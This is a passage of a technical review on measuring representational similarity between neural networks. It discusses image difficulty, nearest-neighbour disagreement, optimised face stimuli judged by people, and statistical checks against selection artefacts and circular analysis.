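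People can often tell which photographs networks will find hard. Nine people saw pairs of photographs, one trivial for networks and one impossible, and picked the harder one 81.4 per cent of the time. In a second experiment, eight people described 300 photographs. Networks were right 64 per cent of the time on photographs with a clear main category and 37 per cent of the time on those without one. Their accuracy was 61 per cent for objects presented normally and 34 per cent for those presented very oddly. Wrong labels in the dataset explained only a small part of the pattern.

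These results are about whether answers are right, so they don't show that models arrange the trivial photographs in the same way.

### Hard images and disagreement between embeddings

To connect difficulty with geometry, researchers need a similarity score for each image. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, used *pointwise normalised kernel alignment*, the cosine between image *i*'s rows *K*ᵢ and *L*ᵢ in the two models' Gram matrices:

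$$\mathrm{PNKA}(i)=\frac{K_i\cdot L_i}{\lVert K_i\rVert\,\lVert L_i\rVert}$$

For the dog by day in models A and C, the rows are (5, 3, −3, −5) and (20, −12, 12, −20), which gives a score of 0.47.

Kolling and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. Average CKA on the 10,000 test images was 0.925, but for each pair about 710 images had a pointwise score below 0.85. The networks were more likely to disagree about the labels of these low-scoring images and to misclassify them.

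Kolling and colleagues also made some images harder on purpose by blurring, warping or adversarially altering a tenth of the test images, and the altered images scored lower than the untouched ones. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation, because it compares randomly degraded images with ordinary ones. The adversarial images are weaker evidence, since they were designed to fool one of the two networks, which would make the two networks diverge even if the images were no harder for other models. All three changes make images less familiar as well as harder.

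Saha and colleagues examined the connection in a larger group of models. They rotated every model's embeddings onto common axes and measured consistency between models as the cosine between the embeddings. Consistency correlated strongly with typicality, and photographs with low consistency tended to look cluttered, ambiguous or unusual. Consistency also rose significantly with the number of models that gave the same label. Like Meding and colleagues, they call this count dichotomous data difficulty, but they treat shared wrong answers as agreement, whereas Meding and colleagues counted them as errors.

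Part of the link between typicality and consistency may come from the cosine, which can make models seem to disagree more about images near the origin. If unusual photographs fall between categories and therefore lie closer to the origin, they will have lower consistency even if the gap between models is the same size as for typical photographs.

On photographs from THINGS, however, Saha and colleagues found no significant difference in consistency between images that people found easier and harder to remember, name or recognise. They conclude that consistency reflects what is difficult for models more than what is difficult for people.

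This may not conflict with the finding that people can pick out the photographs that networks get wrong, because Meding and colleagues asked people to guess what networks would find hard, and used only the most extreme photographs. A person can easily recognise a dog behind a fence and still expect a network to miss it. THINGS consists of good photographs of objects, so they may vary too little in how hard people find them to reveal a connection. Saha and colleagues learned the rotations from ImageNet, which makes the scores less reliable for kinds of object that ImageNet lacks. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that human difficulty doesn't matter.

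Saha and colleagues found that, for language models, the best predictor of a sentence's consistency was how predictable its words were, with a correlation of 0.19 after controlling for other properties. That corresponds to less than 4 per cent of the remaining variation, so most of the disagreement about sentences must have had other sources.

### Predicting disagreement from one model

*Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one model's embedding of a photograph can be used to predict how much other models will disagree about it. If disagreement were mostly chance, the embedding would predict it poorly.

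They measured disagreement by comparing nearest neighbours. For each photograph, they found the 50 most similar images among ImageNet's 1,281,167 training photographs, separately in each model. They then calculated the average share of these neighbours that one model, the *anchor*, had in common with the others:

$$\mathrm{NA}(x)=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M-1}\frac{\lvert N_0(x)\cap N_m(x)\rvert}{50}$$

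Here *N*₀(*x*) is the anchor's set of 50 neighbours, *N*ₘ(*x*) is another model's set, and *M* is the number of models. A low score means strong disagreement. If the anchor shares 10 of its 50 neighbours with one model and 20 with another, the score is (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3.

The main experiment used three models: CLIP, trained on images and captions; DINOv2, trained on images alone; and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. Ma and colleagues trained a small network to predict the overlap from the anchor's embedding, then tested it on 100,000 other photographs.

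| What the small network had to predict | Correlation with the measured overlap |
|---|---|
| Overlap between the anchor and two other models | 0.71–0.75 |
| Overlap among three models, not including the anchor | 0.58 |
| Overlap on nine other image collections | 0.41–0.66 |
| Overlap on photographs with mild noise | 0.73 |
| Overlap on photographs with the heaviest noise | 0.39 |

The correlations in the first row mean that a single embedding accounts for about half of the variation in overlap. The second row matters more, because the anchor's own neighbours affect the overlap measured in the first. CLIP's embedding still explained about a third of the variation when Ma and colleagues used it to predict agreement among DINOv2 and two other models. How much models disagree therefore depends partly on the photograph, not only on the particular pair of models.

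The prediction doesn't show which properties of the photograph matter. If models agree less about sunglasses than about hamsters, for example, a network could predict overlap fairly well just by recognising the object. Predicting each photograph's overlap from the average for its category would show how much of the correlation comes from this. The drop under heavy noise shows that a network trained on clean photographs makes poor predictions about very noisy ones, but not that disagreement about noisy photographs is random.

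### How weak the link with classification risk is

Ma and colleagues also tested whether models disagree more about images that are harder to classify. For each of the nine other collections, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings and calculated its *Brier score* on every image. This score compares the probability the classifier gives each category with the correct value, which is 1 for the true category and 0 for the rest, and adds up the squared differences. It ranges from 0 for a fully confident correct answer to 2 for a fully confident wrong one.

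The link was positive in every collection but weak. The average Kendall correlation between disagreement and the Brier score was 0.18, ranging from 0.09 for cars and satellite images to 0.32 for food. Ignoring ties, Kendall's correlation is the share of image pairs in which the more divisive image also has the higher Brier score, minus the share in which it has the lower score. A correlation of 0.18 therefore means that the more divisive image has the higher score in 59 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure is less than 55 per cent at a correlation of 0.09 and 66 per cent at 0.32.

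If both quantities followed a bell curve, a Kendall correlation of 0.18 would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.28, and difficulty would explain roughly 8 per cent of the variation in disagreement. The average correlation was slightly higher for predicted disagreement than for measured disagreement, at 0.21. Ma and colleagues suggest that the prediction may filter out some of the noise in the measurement.

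The true link could be stronger than these figures suggest. The Brier score reflects difficulty for CLIP alone, while the disagreement involves three models. The neighbours also came from ImageNet, where a satellite image of farmland has few close matches. The link was much clearer on ImageNet and new versions of its test set. In a sample of 10,000 photographs, linear classifiers for all three models were correct on 24.1 per cent of those with an overlap below 0.10 and on 68.3 per cent of those with an overlap of at least 0.40.

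### When difficulty and disagreement come apart

Even on ImageNet, all three classifiers handled nearly a quarter of the most divisive photographs without difficulty. This is less surprising given that ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs in each category. Suppose two models both classify a beagle correctly, and all 50 of its neighbours in each model are other beagles. If the neighbours in one model are beagles in similar poses and those in the other are beagles on similar backgrounds, and pose is unrelated to background, the two sets will share only about two photographs, an overlap of 0.04.

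Models A and C are a smaller example. Both can label all four photographs correctly, but the nearest neighbour of the dog by day is the dog by night in model A and the car by day in model C. The photograph is easy for both models, yet the overlap of nearest neighbours is 0, so difficulty alone can't explain cases like these.

Models can also misclassify an image without disagreeing about it. Suppose a photograph labelled "dog" shows a small dog inside a large car at night. Model A places it with the car by night at (−2, −1), and model B places it at the same point after a quarter turn, (1, −2). Both classify it as a car, so the classification error on this image is 100 per cent, but their labels agree, the image has the same neighbours in both models, and CKA is still 1.

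Real photographs of this kind probably exist among the 11 to 14 per cent that Meding and colleagues found impossible. Some show several objects, and every model may pick the same wrong one. Others are mislabelled in the dataset. If a wolf is labelled as a husky, good models can all place it among the wolves and all count as wrong. Error rates don't show how common these cases are, because two models that both fail may give different labels. Researchers could find out by measuring how closely the models' embeddings agree on the impossible photographs that every model gives the same wrong label.

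The figures from Ma and colleagues don't settle this either. At least one classifier failed on 31.7 per cent of the photographs with high overlap, but that figure doesn't separate photographs on which one classifier failed from those on which three did.

### Why neighbours change easily in crowded regions

Low overlap doesn't always mean a large difference in geometry. If many images lie at almost the same distance from a photograph, a tiny change can replace all of its nearest neighbours. If the images around it are far apart, the same change may replace none of them.

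In the following example, a photograph is compared with four fairly similar images and four very different ones. Its similarity to each of the first four differs by 0.3 between the two models, while its similarity to each of the other four is −10 in both.

| | Crowded region | Sparse region |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities in the first model | 10, 9.9, 9.8, 9.7 | 10, 8, 6, 4 |
| Similarities in the second model | 9.7, 9.6, 10.1, 10 | 9.7, 7.7, 6.3, 4.3 |
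| Overlap of the two nearest neighbours | 0 | 1 |
| Cosine over all eight similarities | 0.9998 | 0.9997 |

The change is the same size in both regions, but the overlap is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Kolling and colleagues' pointwise score, which compares the similarities to all the images, barely changes in either region.

Ma and colleagues did not adjust for crowding, which could affect several of their results. The measure uses only 50 neighbours out of more than a million photographs, so it depends on very fine distinctions in any region with many similar images. An embedding also contains clues to how crowded its region is, so the small network may partly predict crowding instead of a deeper disagreement. When Ma and colleagues trained the network on overlaps calculated from only 100,000 reference photographs, the correlation with the full measure fell to 82.3 per cent of its earlier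 value. Which images count as divisive therefore depends partly on how many others surround them.

One check is to record the distance to each photograph's 50th neighbour and compare only photographs with similar distances. Another is to calculate the pointwise score alongside the overlap. If both scores are low, the image's position relative to the whole set differs between the models, and reshuffling among close neighbours can't be the only cause. If only the overlap is low, the disagreement is confined to fine detail. That disagreement may still be real, as with the beagles, but it doesn't show that the models represent the photograph in completely different ways. The pointwise score has the opposite weakness, because large differences between categories can dominate it and hide disagreement within them.

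### Matching the two sets on difficulty

A random baseline set will usually contain easier photographs than a divergent set, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of other differences. Researchers can address this by matching each divergent photograph with one of similar difficulty from the same category, chosen without regard to how much models disagree about it.

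For example, suppose the average disagreement is 0.2 on easy photographs and 0.5 on hard ones. A random set in which half of the photographs are hard then averages 0.35. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the photographs in a divergent set are hard, and that the set averages 0.55, which is 0.20 above the random set. A matched baseline, also with 90 per cent hard photographs, averages 0.47. Difficulty therefore accounts for 0.12 of the gap, and only the remaining 0.08 must be explained by something else.

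Matching on category matters because some kinds of object are much harder to classify than others. Meding and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of bird photographs were trivial for every network, compared with 20 per cent of photographs of tools, containers and similar objects. Without matching, a search for divergent images could select mostly tools, and the difficulty of that category could be mistaken for a finding about the models.

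The measure of difficulty should come from people or from held-out models. If researchers match images on label agreement among the models they are comparing, they may remove some of the difference they want to find, because different geometries often lead models to give different labels. Held-out models largely avoid this problem, but researchers need enough of them. With only three, the error rate for each photograph is so rough that the matched sets could still differ in difficulty.

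A stricter test limits both sets to photographs that every model classifies correctly. If the divergent photographs still produce a lower CKA than the baseline, misclassification can't be the reason. The two sets could still differ in typicality, so researchers would also need to match them on it, using embeddings from a model outside the comparison.

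## Face pairs built to separate six models and judged by 864 people

A divergent set can match its baseline more closely if both start from the same images. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, did this with pairs of faces. They generated random pairs, altered the faces until six neural networks gave conflicting estimates of how alike the two faces in each pair were, and had 864 people judge either random or altered pairs. This method targets distances across a whole set of faces, whereas Golan and colleagues designed images that classifiers would label differently, and principal distortions separate models around a single photograph.

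Random faces had not distinguished well between models. *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance* (Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues, 2022) compared 16 models with the judgements of 26 people, who arranged 232 pairs of faces by dissimilarity. Distances in the Basel Face Model, the statistical model that generated the faces, predicted these judgements as well as leading neural networks did.

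Guo and colleagues suggest two reasons for such ties. Flexible networks may make similar predictions about images like those they were trained on. Faces that differ in overall shape also tend to differ in colour and surface detail, so a model that compares pixels and a model that compares identities can rank random pairs in much the same order.

### Six training tasks and one architecture

All six models are VGG-16 networks, a convolutional design with 16 layers, so architecture can't explain the differences between them. They differ in their training tasks and training images:

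| Training task | Synthetic faces | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the person | yes | yes |
| Compress the image and rebuild it (autoencoder) | yes | yes |
| Recover the settings that produced the image (inverse rendering) | yes | no |
| Name the object | no | yes |

The synthetic faces come from the Basel Face Model, which turns a list of numbers for shape, surface colouring, expression, pose and lighting into an image. The inverse-rendering network estimates 508 of these numbers from the image. The object network learned from ImageNet, and the other two photograph-trained networks learned from pictures of real faces.

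### Why a second copy of each model matters

Each set contains 72 pairs of faces, divided into 12 trials of six pairs. A network's layer predicts the dissimilarity of a pair from the squared straight-line distance between its embeddings of the two faces. To measure how well one network predicts another, Guo and colleagues correlate the two networks' six dissimilarities within each trial, then average the 12 correlations to get *ψ* in the formula below.

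They trained each model several times from different random starting weights, and call each trained copy an *instance*. During the optimisation, one instance of model *m* stands in for the human participants and supplies the dissimilarities *ỹ*ᵐ. A second one, the reference instance, supplies the predictions *ŷ*ᵐ. The value of a face set *ξ* for identifying model *m* is then

$$u(\xi,m)=f\!\left[\psi(\tilde y^{m},\hat y^{m})-\max_{m'\neq m}\psi(\tilde y^{m},\hat y^{m'})\right]$$

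A face set is good if a second copy of the model that produced the data predicts those data better than the best rival model does. The full objective averages *u* over the six models. The function *f*(*x*) = −*e*^(−10*x*) gives the most weight to models that the set would misidentify. Raising the difference in brackets from −0.3 to 0 improves *f* by about 19, while raising it from 0 to 0.3 improves it by only 0.95.

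The version that the researchers used also takes each of the 16 layers in turn as the source of the data. It then represents the second copy and the rivals each by its own best-fitting layer. Otherwise, much of the optimisation would go towards separating neighbouring layers of the same network.

Without the correlation between the two copies, the objective would reward any set on which different models make different predictions. Two imaginary face sets show the danger:

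| | Correlation with own copy | Correlation with best rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Set 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The difference between the columns is larger for set 1, so set 1 separates the models better. Set 2 has the lower correlation with the rival, but the model's own copy disagrees with it almost as much as the rival does, so most of that disagreement comes from chance differences in training. Guo and colleagues list Hosseini and colleagues' method for choosing low-agreement images among those that omit the comparison between copies. The Re-Align image score also omits it, because it uses only the average CKA between models.

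Chance differences in training can have large effects on a network's representational geometry. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, changing only the random starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 84.4 to 85.9 per cent, but in the final layer their tables of distances among 1,000 images shared on average only 44 per cent of their variance. The figure never fell below 71 per cent for a second small architecture or 62 per cent for AlexNet.

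Distances between the category averages were much more consistent, sharing 88 per cent of their variance. The copies therefore differed mainly in how they arranged images within each category. If other classifiers behave the same way, a search within one category is especially likely to find differences that retraining would not reproduce.

Retraining does not always change a network this much. *Visual perception of liquids* compared 100 copies of one network that differed in their starting weights and the order of their training images. Their activity was very similar according to CKA, especially in the first layer. CKA gives most weight to the directions along which activity varies most, so it may have missed some variation of the kind Mehrer and colleagues found.

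Faces optimised without a second copy can also separate models. In *Face-Off*, Guo, Golan and colleagues optimised 24 faces for a brain-scanning study of one person. They used one instance of each model, which fixed the first correlation in the formula at 1. The optimised faces revealed many significant differences between the models, while the baseline faces did not identify a best model. The second copy is best seen as a precaution that is most useful when retraining changes a model a lot.

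### Growing random and optimised sets from the same seed

Guo and colleagues used three kinds of face: synthetic faces seen from the front, synthetic faces in varied poses, and photorealistic faces generated by StyleGAN3. People judged 12 random sets and 12 optimised sets of each kind. Each optimised set started from the same random seed as one of the random sets, and the program then adjusted the numbers describing its faces for up to 1,000 steps to raise the objective.

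The researchers kept each shape and colouring parameter of the synthetic faces within two standard deviations of the average face, because the optimiser would otherwise have produced caricatures. For the photorealistic faces, they added a penalty for images that a face detector no longer recognised as faces.

The paired sets share a seed, so any consistent difference between them must come from the optimisation. But the pairing doesn't show which property of the faces caused the difference, because the optimised faces could be more unusual than the random ones as well as better at separating the models.

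In the sets with varied poses, the two faces in every pair look in directions 45 degrees apart, and all six pairs in a trial use the same two directions. The difference in direction changes many pixels but not the faces' identities, so it helps distinguish models that compare images from models that compare identities.

### Recovering a known model from noisy data

Disagreement between models is useful in an experiment only if it can be detected despite measurement noise. To test this, Guo and colleagues used *model recovery*, a simulation that generates data from one model and checks whether the analysis can identify that model. They had trained a third instance of each model and kept it out of the optimisation. They took dissimilarities from one layer of this held-out instance and added random noise. Recovery succeeded if the reference instance of the same model fitted the noisy data better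 than any of the other five models did. They repeated this for every model and layer, with 1,000 draws of noise at each noise level.

Recovery was more accurate with the optimised sets than with the random sets for all three kinds of face. The optimiser never had access to the third instance of each model, so quirks of the two instances it used probably don't explain the result. However, the test covers only new trainings of the same six models, not new kinds of model.

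The procedure favours the optimised sets in two ways. The size of the noise depended on how much each layer's dissimilarities varied on random faces, so an optimised set could resist the noise by containing larger differences. The researchers also produced 36 candidate sets for each kind of face, excluded those with unnatural images, and used recovery accuracy to choose 12 of the rest. The third instances were therefore used in this choice, although they were held out of the optimisation. The recovery results show how well the best sets work, and a typical optimised set would probably do worse.

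The choice is less of a problem for the human results because it was based on simulations, not people's answers. It could have made differences between the models easier to detect, but it was made without information about which model people would resemble.

### Comparing orders instead of distances

Twelve people judged each set. In each trial, they dragged the six pairs up or down the screen according to how different the two faces looked, and they did every trial twice. The analysis kept only the order of the pairs, and compared it with a model's order using Spearman's rank correlation. For six pairs without ties, this is

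$$\rho=1-\frac{\sum d^{2}}{35}$$

where *d* is the difference between a pair's rank according to the model and its rank according to the person. The score is 1 if the orders are the same, 0.94 if two neighbouring pairs have swapped places, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

As in rank-based RSA, only the order of a model's distances matters, so squaring them all has no effect and one very large distance can't dominate the result. The optimisation used ordinary correlation instead, because ranks change in jumps and the program needs gradual improvements to follow.

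No one knew in advance which layer of each network would best match people's judgments. For each participant, Guo and colleagues chose the layer that best predicted the judgments of the other people who saw the same set, then tested that layer on the participant's own judgments. This prevents a model from scoring well merely because one of its 16 layers happened to fit that person.

Because people disagree, even a perfect model could reach only the noise ceiling. The researchers estimated its lower bound by averaging the rankings of 11 participants and correlating the result with the ranking of the twelfth, repeating this for every participant. For the upper bound, they included the twelfth participant's ranking in the average.

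### What the optimised faces revealed

The table shows which models no other model significantly outperformed. The last two columns give differences in average correlation after a Fisher transformation, which barely changes small correlations but stretches those near 1. "Synthetic" and "photo" refer to the training images.

| Faces | Models that no rival significantly beat | Inverse rendering minus synthetic autoencoder | Noise ceiling minus best model |
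|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal, random | All six | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.14 |
| Frontal, optimised | All except synthetic identification and synthetic autoencoder | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Varied pose, random | Inverse rendering, synthetic identification, photo autoencoder, object naming | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Varied pose, optimised | Inverse rendering, photo autoencoder | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Photorealistic, random | Photo identification | 0.12 | 0.42 |
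| Photorealistic, optimised | Object naming, photo identification | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.52 |

On random frontal faces, none of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly. On the optimised versions of these faces, four models clearly beat the other two. Varying the pose separated some models even on random faces, and optimisation then increased the gap between inverse rendering and the synthetic autoencoder from 0.07 to 0.31. We would expect these results if the models differed in ways that matter for human perception and random faces hid the differences.

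The Fisher transformation makes the sizes of these gaps hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues applied it to each trial separately, after slightly reducing perfect correlations to avoid infinite values. An exact match then counts as about 7.25, while an order with two neighbouring items swapped counts as 1.76. A model that gets a few more trials exactly right can therefore score much higher. The gap of 0.31 was also measured on faces designed to separate the models, so it doesn't measure how much they differ on the faces people normally see.

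The researchers report that optimisation largely preserved the order of the models within each kind of face. This holds for the synthetic faces, where no significant difference changed direction. On the photorealistic faces, however, inverse rendering beat synthetic identification by 0.10 in the random sets but lost to it by 0.09 in the optimised ones, and both differences were significant. Inverse rendering's lead over the synthetic autoencoder also disappeared.

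Optimising the face pairs makes the models' predictions differ from one another, but it can't guarantee a larger gap in how well the models match human judgements. If people order the pairs in a way that resembles neither model's prediction, both models score badly and the gap between them can shrink. This may have happened with the photorealistic faces, where inverse rendering and the synthetic autoencoder both scored about 0.8 below the noise ceiling after optimisation.

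### A different winner for each kind of face

Inverse rendering and the photo autoencoder were among the best models on both kinds of optimised synthetic face. On photorealistic faces, photo identification and object naming did best, and the photo autoencoder had the lowest average on the optimised sets. When Guo and colleagues pooled all six conditions, object naming, photo identification and inverse rendering led, with no significant differences among them. They suggest that all three models emphasise the structure of a face over its exact pixels.

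Part of the pattern may come from similarity between the training and test images. The inverse-rendering network was trained on faces from the same generator that produced the synthetic test faces, and the photo-trained identification network learned from pictures much closer to the photorealistic ones. Similarity can't explain the whole pattern, because on optimised frontal faces, which were synthetic, training on photographs beat training on synthetic faces by 0.09 for identification and 0.22 for autoencoding. When the pose varied, though, synthetic training was ahead by 0.19 for identification on the optimised sets.

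The layer that best matched people's judgements also varied with the kind of face. Middle layers did best on frontal faces. When the pose varied, early layers did best in some models and late layers in others. On photorealistic faces, late layers did best in the two leading models. So no single layer of any of these networks seems to hold the geometry that people use for all three kinds of face.

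Every model was significantly below the noise ceiling in every condition. In the pooled results, the best model was 0.44 below the ceiling and only 0.15 above the worst model. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that the six models differ than that any of them is right.

The models shared one architecture, which made the comparison between training tasks cleaner, but transformers or networks with feedback connections might produce a different ranking. Each task was also implemented in only one way. Retraining a model from new starting weights tests whether its geometry is repeatable, but not whether a different method of training, such as another way to train an autoencoder, would give the same result.

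### How fitting models to people can hide their differences

Adjusting the models to human judgements before comparing them could bring them closer to the noise ceiling, but Guo and colleagues deliberately did not do this. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) shows the drawbacks such an adjustment can have. It uses about 4.5 million judgements, in each of which a person picked the odd one out from photographs of three objects.

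A common method multiplies a model's embeddings *X* by a table of weights *W*, which the researcher fits to the judgements. The table of similarities then changes from *XX*ᵀ to

$$S=XWW^{\top}X^{\top}$$

The weights can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes the geometry. For example, fitting models A and C to the same judgements could remove the whole difference between them, raising their CKA from 0.47 to 1.

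Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision models in this way. Before fitting, the models predicted people's choices with 36.9 to 53.7 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 33.3. After fitting, accuracy ranged from 50.7 to 59.6 per cent. Every model improved, and the gap between the best and the worst narrowed from 16.8 to 8.9 percentage points.

The researchers then ran a model recovery test. Each fitted model in turn produced artificial answers to new sets of three photographs, with enough randomness to match the disagreement among real people. All 20 models, including the one that had produced the answers, then learned new weights from these answers, starting from their original embeddings. The researchers checked which model best predicted answers about photographs it had not been fitted to.

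With a few thousand answers for fitting, the method identified the right model less than 20 per cent of the time. The rate was still below 50 per cent with 100,000 answers and below 80 per cent with 4.2 million. Guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time, so the method does better than chance, but it would still often pick the wrong model even in an enormous experiment. The errors were also systematic, because the method repeatedly picked one model, a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, for data that other models had produced.

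The models' geometries help explain the errors. Before fitting, different models' tables of distances typically correlated at between 0.2 and 0.5. Fitting made all the models' geometries more human-like and much more similar to one another. Models whose geometry had changed most were harder to recover when the data came from them. Reducing every model to 500 dimensions, so that all had the same number of adjustable weights, did not help.

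Even the type of architecture became hard to identify. In a larger test with 30 models, the winner matched the true source's type, convolutional or transformer, only about 70 per cent of the time. A study that fits its models first could therefore miss a difference between architectures that would show up in an unfitted comparison.

Restricting the weights made the true model easier to recover but lowered the accuracy of the predictions. Avitan and Golan suggest that images designed to make models disagree could ease this trade-off, but they tested only randomly chosen photographs. This might not work, because images that separate the original geometries might not separate the fitted ones. An optimiser could allow for this by refitting the models to each candidate set of images and rewarding only the disagreement that remained.

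Recovery tests are also limited because the true model is always among the candidates in the simulation, whereas the process behind real human judgements probably isn't. Better images or stricter fitting wouldn't change this. A face set can be excellent for identifying which of six networks produced simulated data and still leave researchers choosing among six wrong explanations of human judgements. The best of the six can then change with the faces, as it did between the synthetic and photorealistic sets.

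## What the cases share and how to test for a selection artefact

Most of the experiments described so far began with a search for disagreement. Part of the disagreement such a search finds comes from quirks of the models it used. Simple statistics show how much of the disagreement should remain when other models are tested.

### How much disagreement a search creates by itself

Suppose a researcher scores 50,000 photographs, the size of the ImageNet validation set, by how much a group of models disagrees about each one, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. Suppose also that the true disagreement is the same for every photograph, so the scores vary only because of these particular models' quirks. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chosen photographs will average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the researcher then scores all the photographs again using held-out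 models with different quirks, the chosen ones will average about the same as the rest.

Usually some of the variation is real. If *r* is the share of the variance that would reappear in another group of models, then

$$\text{expected excess on held-out models}=r\times\text{excess on the models used in the search}$$

The table gives the excess in standard deviations for three sizes of divergent set.

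| Photographs kept out of 50,000 | Models used in the search | Held-out models, if none of the variance is real | Held-out models, if half is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.40 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 2.42 | 0 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 3.17 | 0 | 1.58 |

Selecting images more strictly makes the models appear to disagree more, whether or not the disagreement is real. Even a very high disagreement score on the models used in the search is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between them.

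Researchers can estimate *r* before they choose any images by splitting the models at random into two equal groups and scoring every photograph separately with each group. The correlation between the two sets of scores estimates *r* for groups of that size. If the models' quirks are independent, doubling the group size halves the variance from quirks, which would raise an *r* of 1/2 to 2/3. Closely related models share quirks, though, so a random split of ten ResNets would overestimate how well the scores carry over to transformers.

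This calculation applies to photographs scored one at a time. A search over whole sets, such as the simulated annealing used to choose the dog photographs, can try far more combinations than there are photographs, so it has more opportunities to exploit quirks.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists call this problem *circular analysis* or *double dipping*, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2009. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as using the same data both to choose what to test and to test it. In its example, researchers record neurons before and after a manipulation and find no overall change. When they group the neurons by initial activity, they find that the quiet ones have become more active. Noise alone can produce this result, because some neurons looked quiet only by chance and returned to their usual level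 in the second recording. The top 1,000 photographs are like neurons that looked unusually active in the first recording.

*Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of brain activity during the recall of personal memories, considers several ways to avoid the problem. Researchers can choose brain regions by a criterion that doesn't favour either condition, choose them using independent data, or analyse the whole brain. The study took the last approach, and the regions with the largest increases in activity were mostly missing from the networks it found. Choosing those regions in advance would have changed which networks appeared as well as how strong they looked.

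All three solutions have counterparts in research on images. Cheung and colleagues based their pictures of squares on a hypothesis instead of finding them through a search. Researchers can also choose images with one group of models and test them on another, or report results for a complete collection of images.

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* distinguishes this circular analysis of noise from circular analysis of knowledge, in which researchers present something already known as a discovery because they tested it against too weak an alternative. Comparing a set of dog photographs with a mixed set could lead to the same mistake. We already know that removing differences between categories can lower CKA, so the drop is a discovery only if it is larger than the drop random dog photographs would produce.

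### Held-out models and retrained copies

Seven checks can separate a real difference from the artefacts. Their order matters because a result from people or brains is hard to interpret if the disagreement would disappear with another group of models.

The procedure starts by using held-out models to reveal selection artefacts. Before searching for images, researchers divide the models into two groups, each with examples of every kind they want to compare. Closely related models, such as two sizes of the same network, should go in the same group. Researchers then use one group to search for images and measure the result on the other.

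The two groups' raw scores aren't directly comparable, because one group may contain more similar models. It is better to compare how far each group's disagreement *D* on the divergent set exceeds its disagreement on a random baseline set:

$$R=\frac{D_{\text{held-out}}(\text{divergent})-D_{\text{held-out}}(\text{random})}{D_{\text{search}}(\text{divergent})-D_{\text{search}}(\text{random})}$$

Suppose the models used in the search score 0.58 on the divergent set and 0.45 on the random one, while the held-out models score 0.55 and 0.46. The held-out models score only 0.03 lower on the divergent set, but *R* is 0.09 / 0.13, or 0.69, so their excess over the random set is nearly a third smaller. An *R* near 0 would count against a real difference.

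Models stop being fully held out once their scores guide the search. According to Re-Align's report on the dog photographs, the team added proxies with other image resolutions because its first image set had scored worse in the official evaluation than on its own proxies. The change was sensible, but it let the official models influence the second set. Re-Align also counted 90 attempts at the image task. If 90 equally good sets differed only by luck, the best would average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A competition could avoid this by keeping a second group of models for a single final score.

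Finding a difference again in held-out models also doesn't show what caused it. In the collection that Ciernik and colleagues studied, only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, was supervised. A difference between supervised and image-text models could therefore reappear in new models of both kinds and still come from the training data.

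The next check measures how much retrained copies of one model, which differ only by chance, disagree on the divergent set. If convolutional networks and transformers disagree no more than these copies do, the images provide no evidence of a difference specific to either design.

In an earlier version of the face experiment, *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested how much a second copy of each network helps. They optimised ten sets of faces with two copies of each network and ten with only one, then measured model recovery on a third copy. Using one copy lowered accuracy only slightly, but their six networks had very different training tasks. A second copy would probably matter more if the networks differed from one another about as much as copies of the same network do.

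### A baseline that shares the images' other properties

After checking the models, researchers need to compare the divergent images with a random baseline set matched on category and difficulty. If the gap disappears after matching, the earlier result came from the mix of categories in the set or from how hard the images were.

Random sets vary too, so one baseline set isn't enough. Researchers can draw 1,000 matched sets and count how many make the held-out models disagree at least as much as the divergent set does. If 200 do, the divergent set is not unusual. If none do, the difference is unlikely to be due to a chance draw of the baseline.

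A search can also change properties that nobody thought to match. Golan, Guo and colleagues therefore made a third set of faces, besides the random and optimised ones. In each trial, one pair was identical, one was as different as the face generator's limits allowed, and the other four were spread evenly in between. People's judgements of these pairs were very consistent, but all six models predicted them almost as well as possible, with only small differences between models. A wide range of dissimilarity was therefore not enough to separate the models, so something else about the optimised faces must have separated them.

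### Other measures, outliers and models with a known answer

The fourth check is to repeat the comparison with a second similarity measure that has different invariances, which helps reveal scale artefacts and images that exploit a weakness of one formula. If the images were chosen to lower CKA, researchers could use the overlap of nearest neighbours or a rank-based version of RSA. They should choose the second measure in advance, since trying several and reporting the one that agrees would be another kind of double dipping.

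Ciernik and colleagues compared linear CKA with RSA and with a version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours. On ordinary datasets, the average scores from all three correlated strongly across pairs of models. If a divergent set has a very low CKA but ordinary scores on the other two measures, the low score may reflect a peculiarity of CKA. The measures could also disagree because the models differ only in their large-scale arrangement, so this result would limit the claim that the models' geometry really differs without disproving it.

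Next, researchers should recalculate the score with a debiased estimator and without the images that have the largest embeddings. They should apply the same rule to the baseline, because removing outliers can change its score too. If removing 1 per cent of the divergent set brings its score back to the baseline, the other 99 per cent provide no evidence of a difference.

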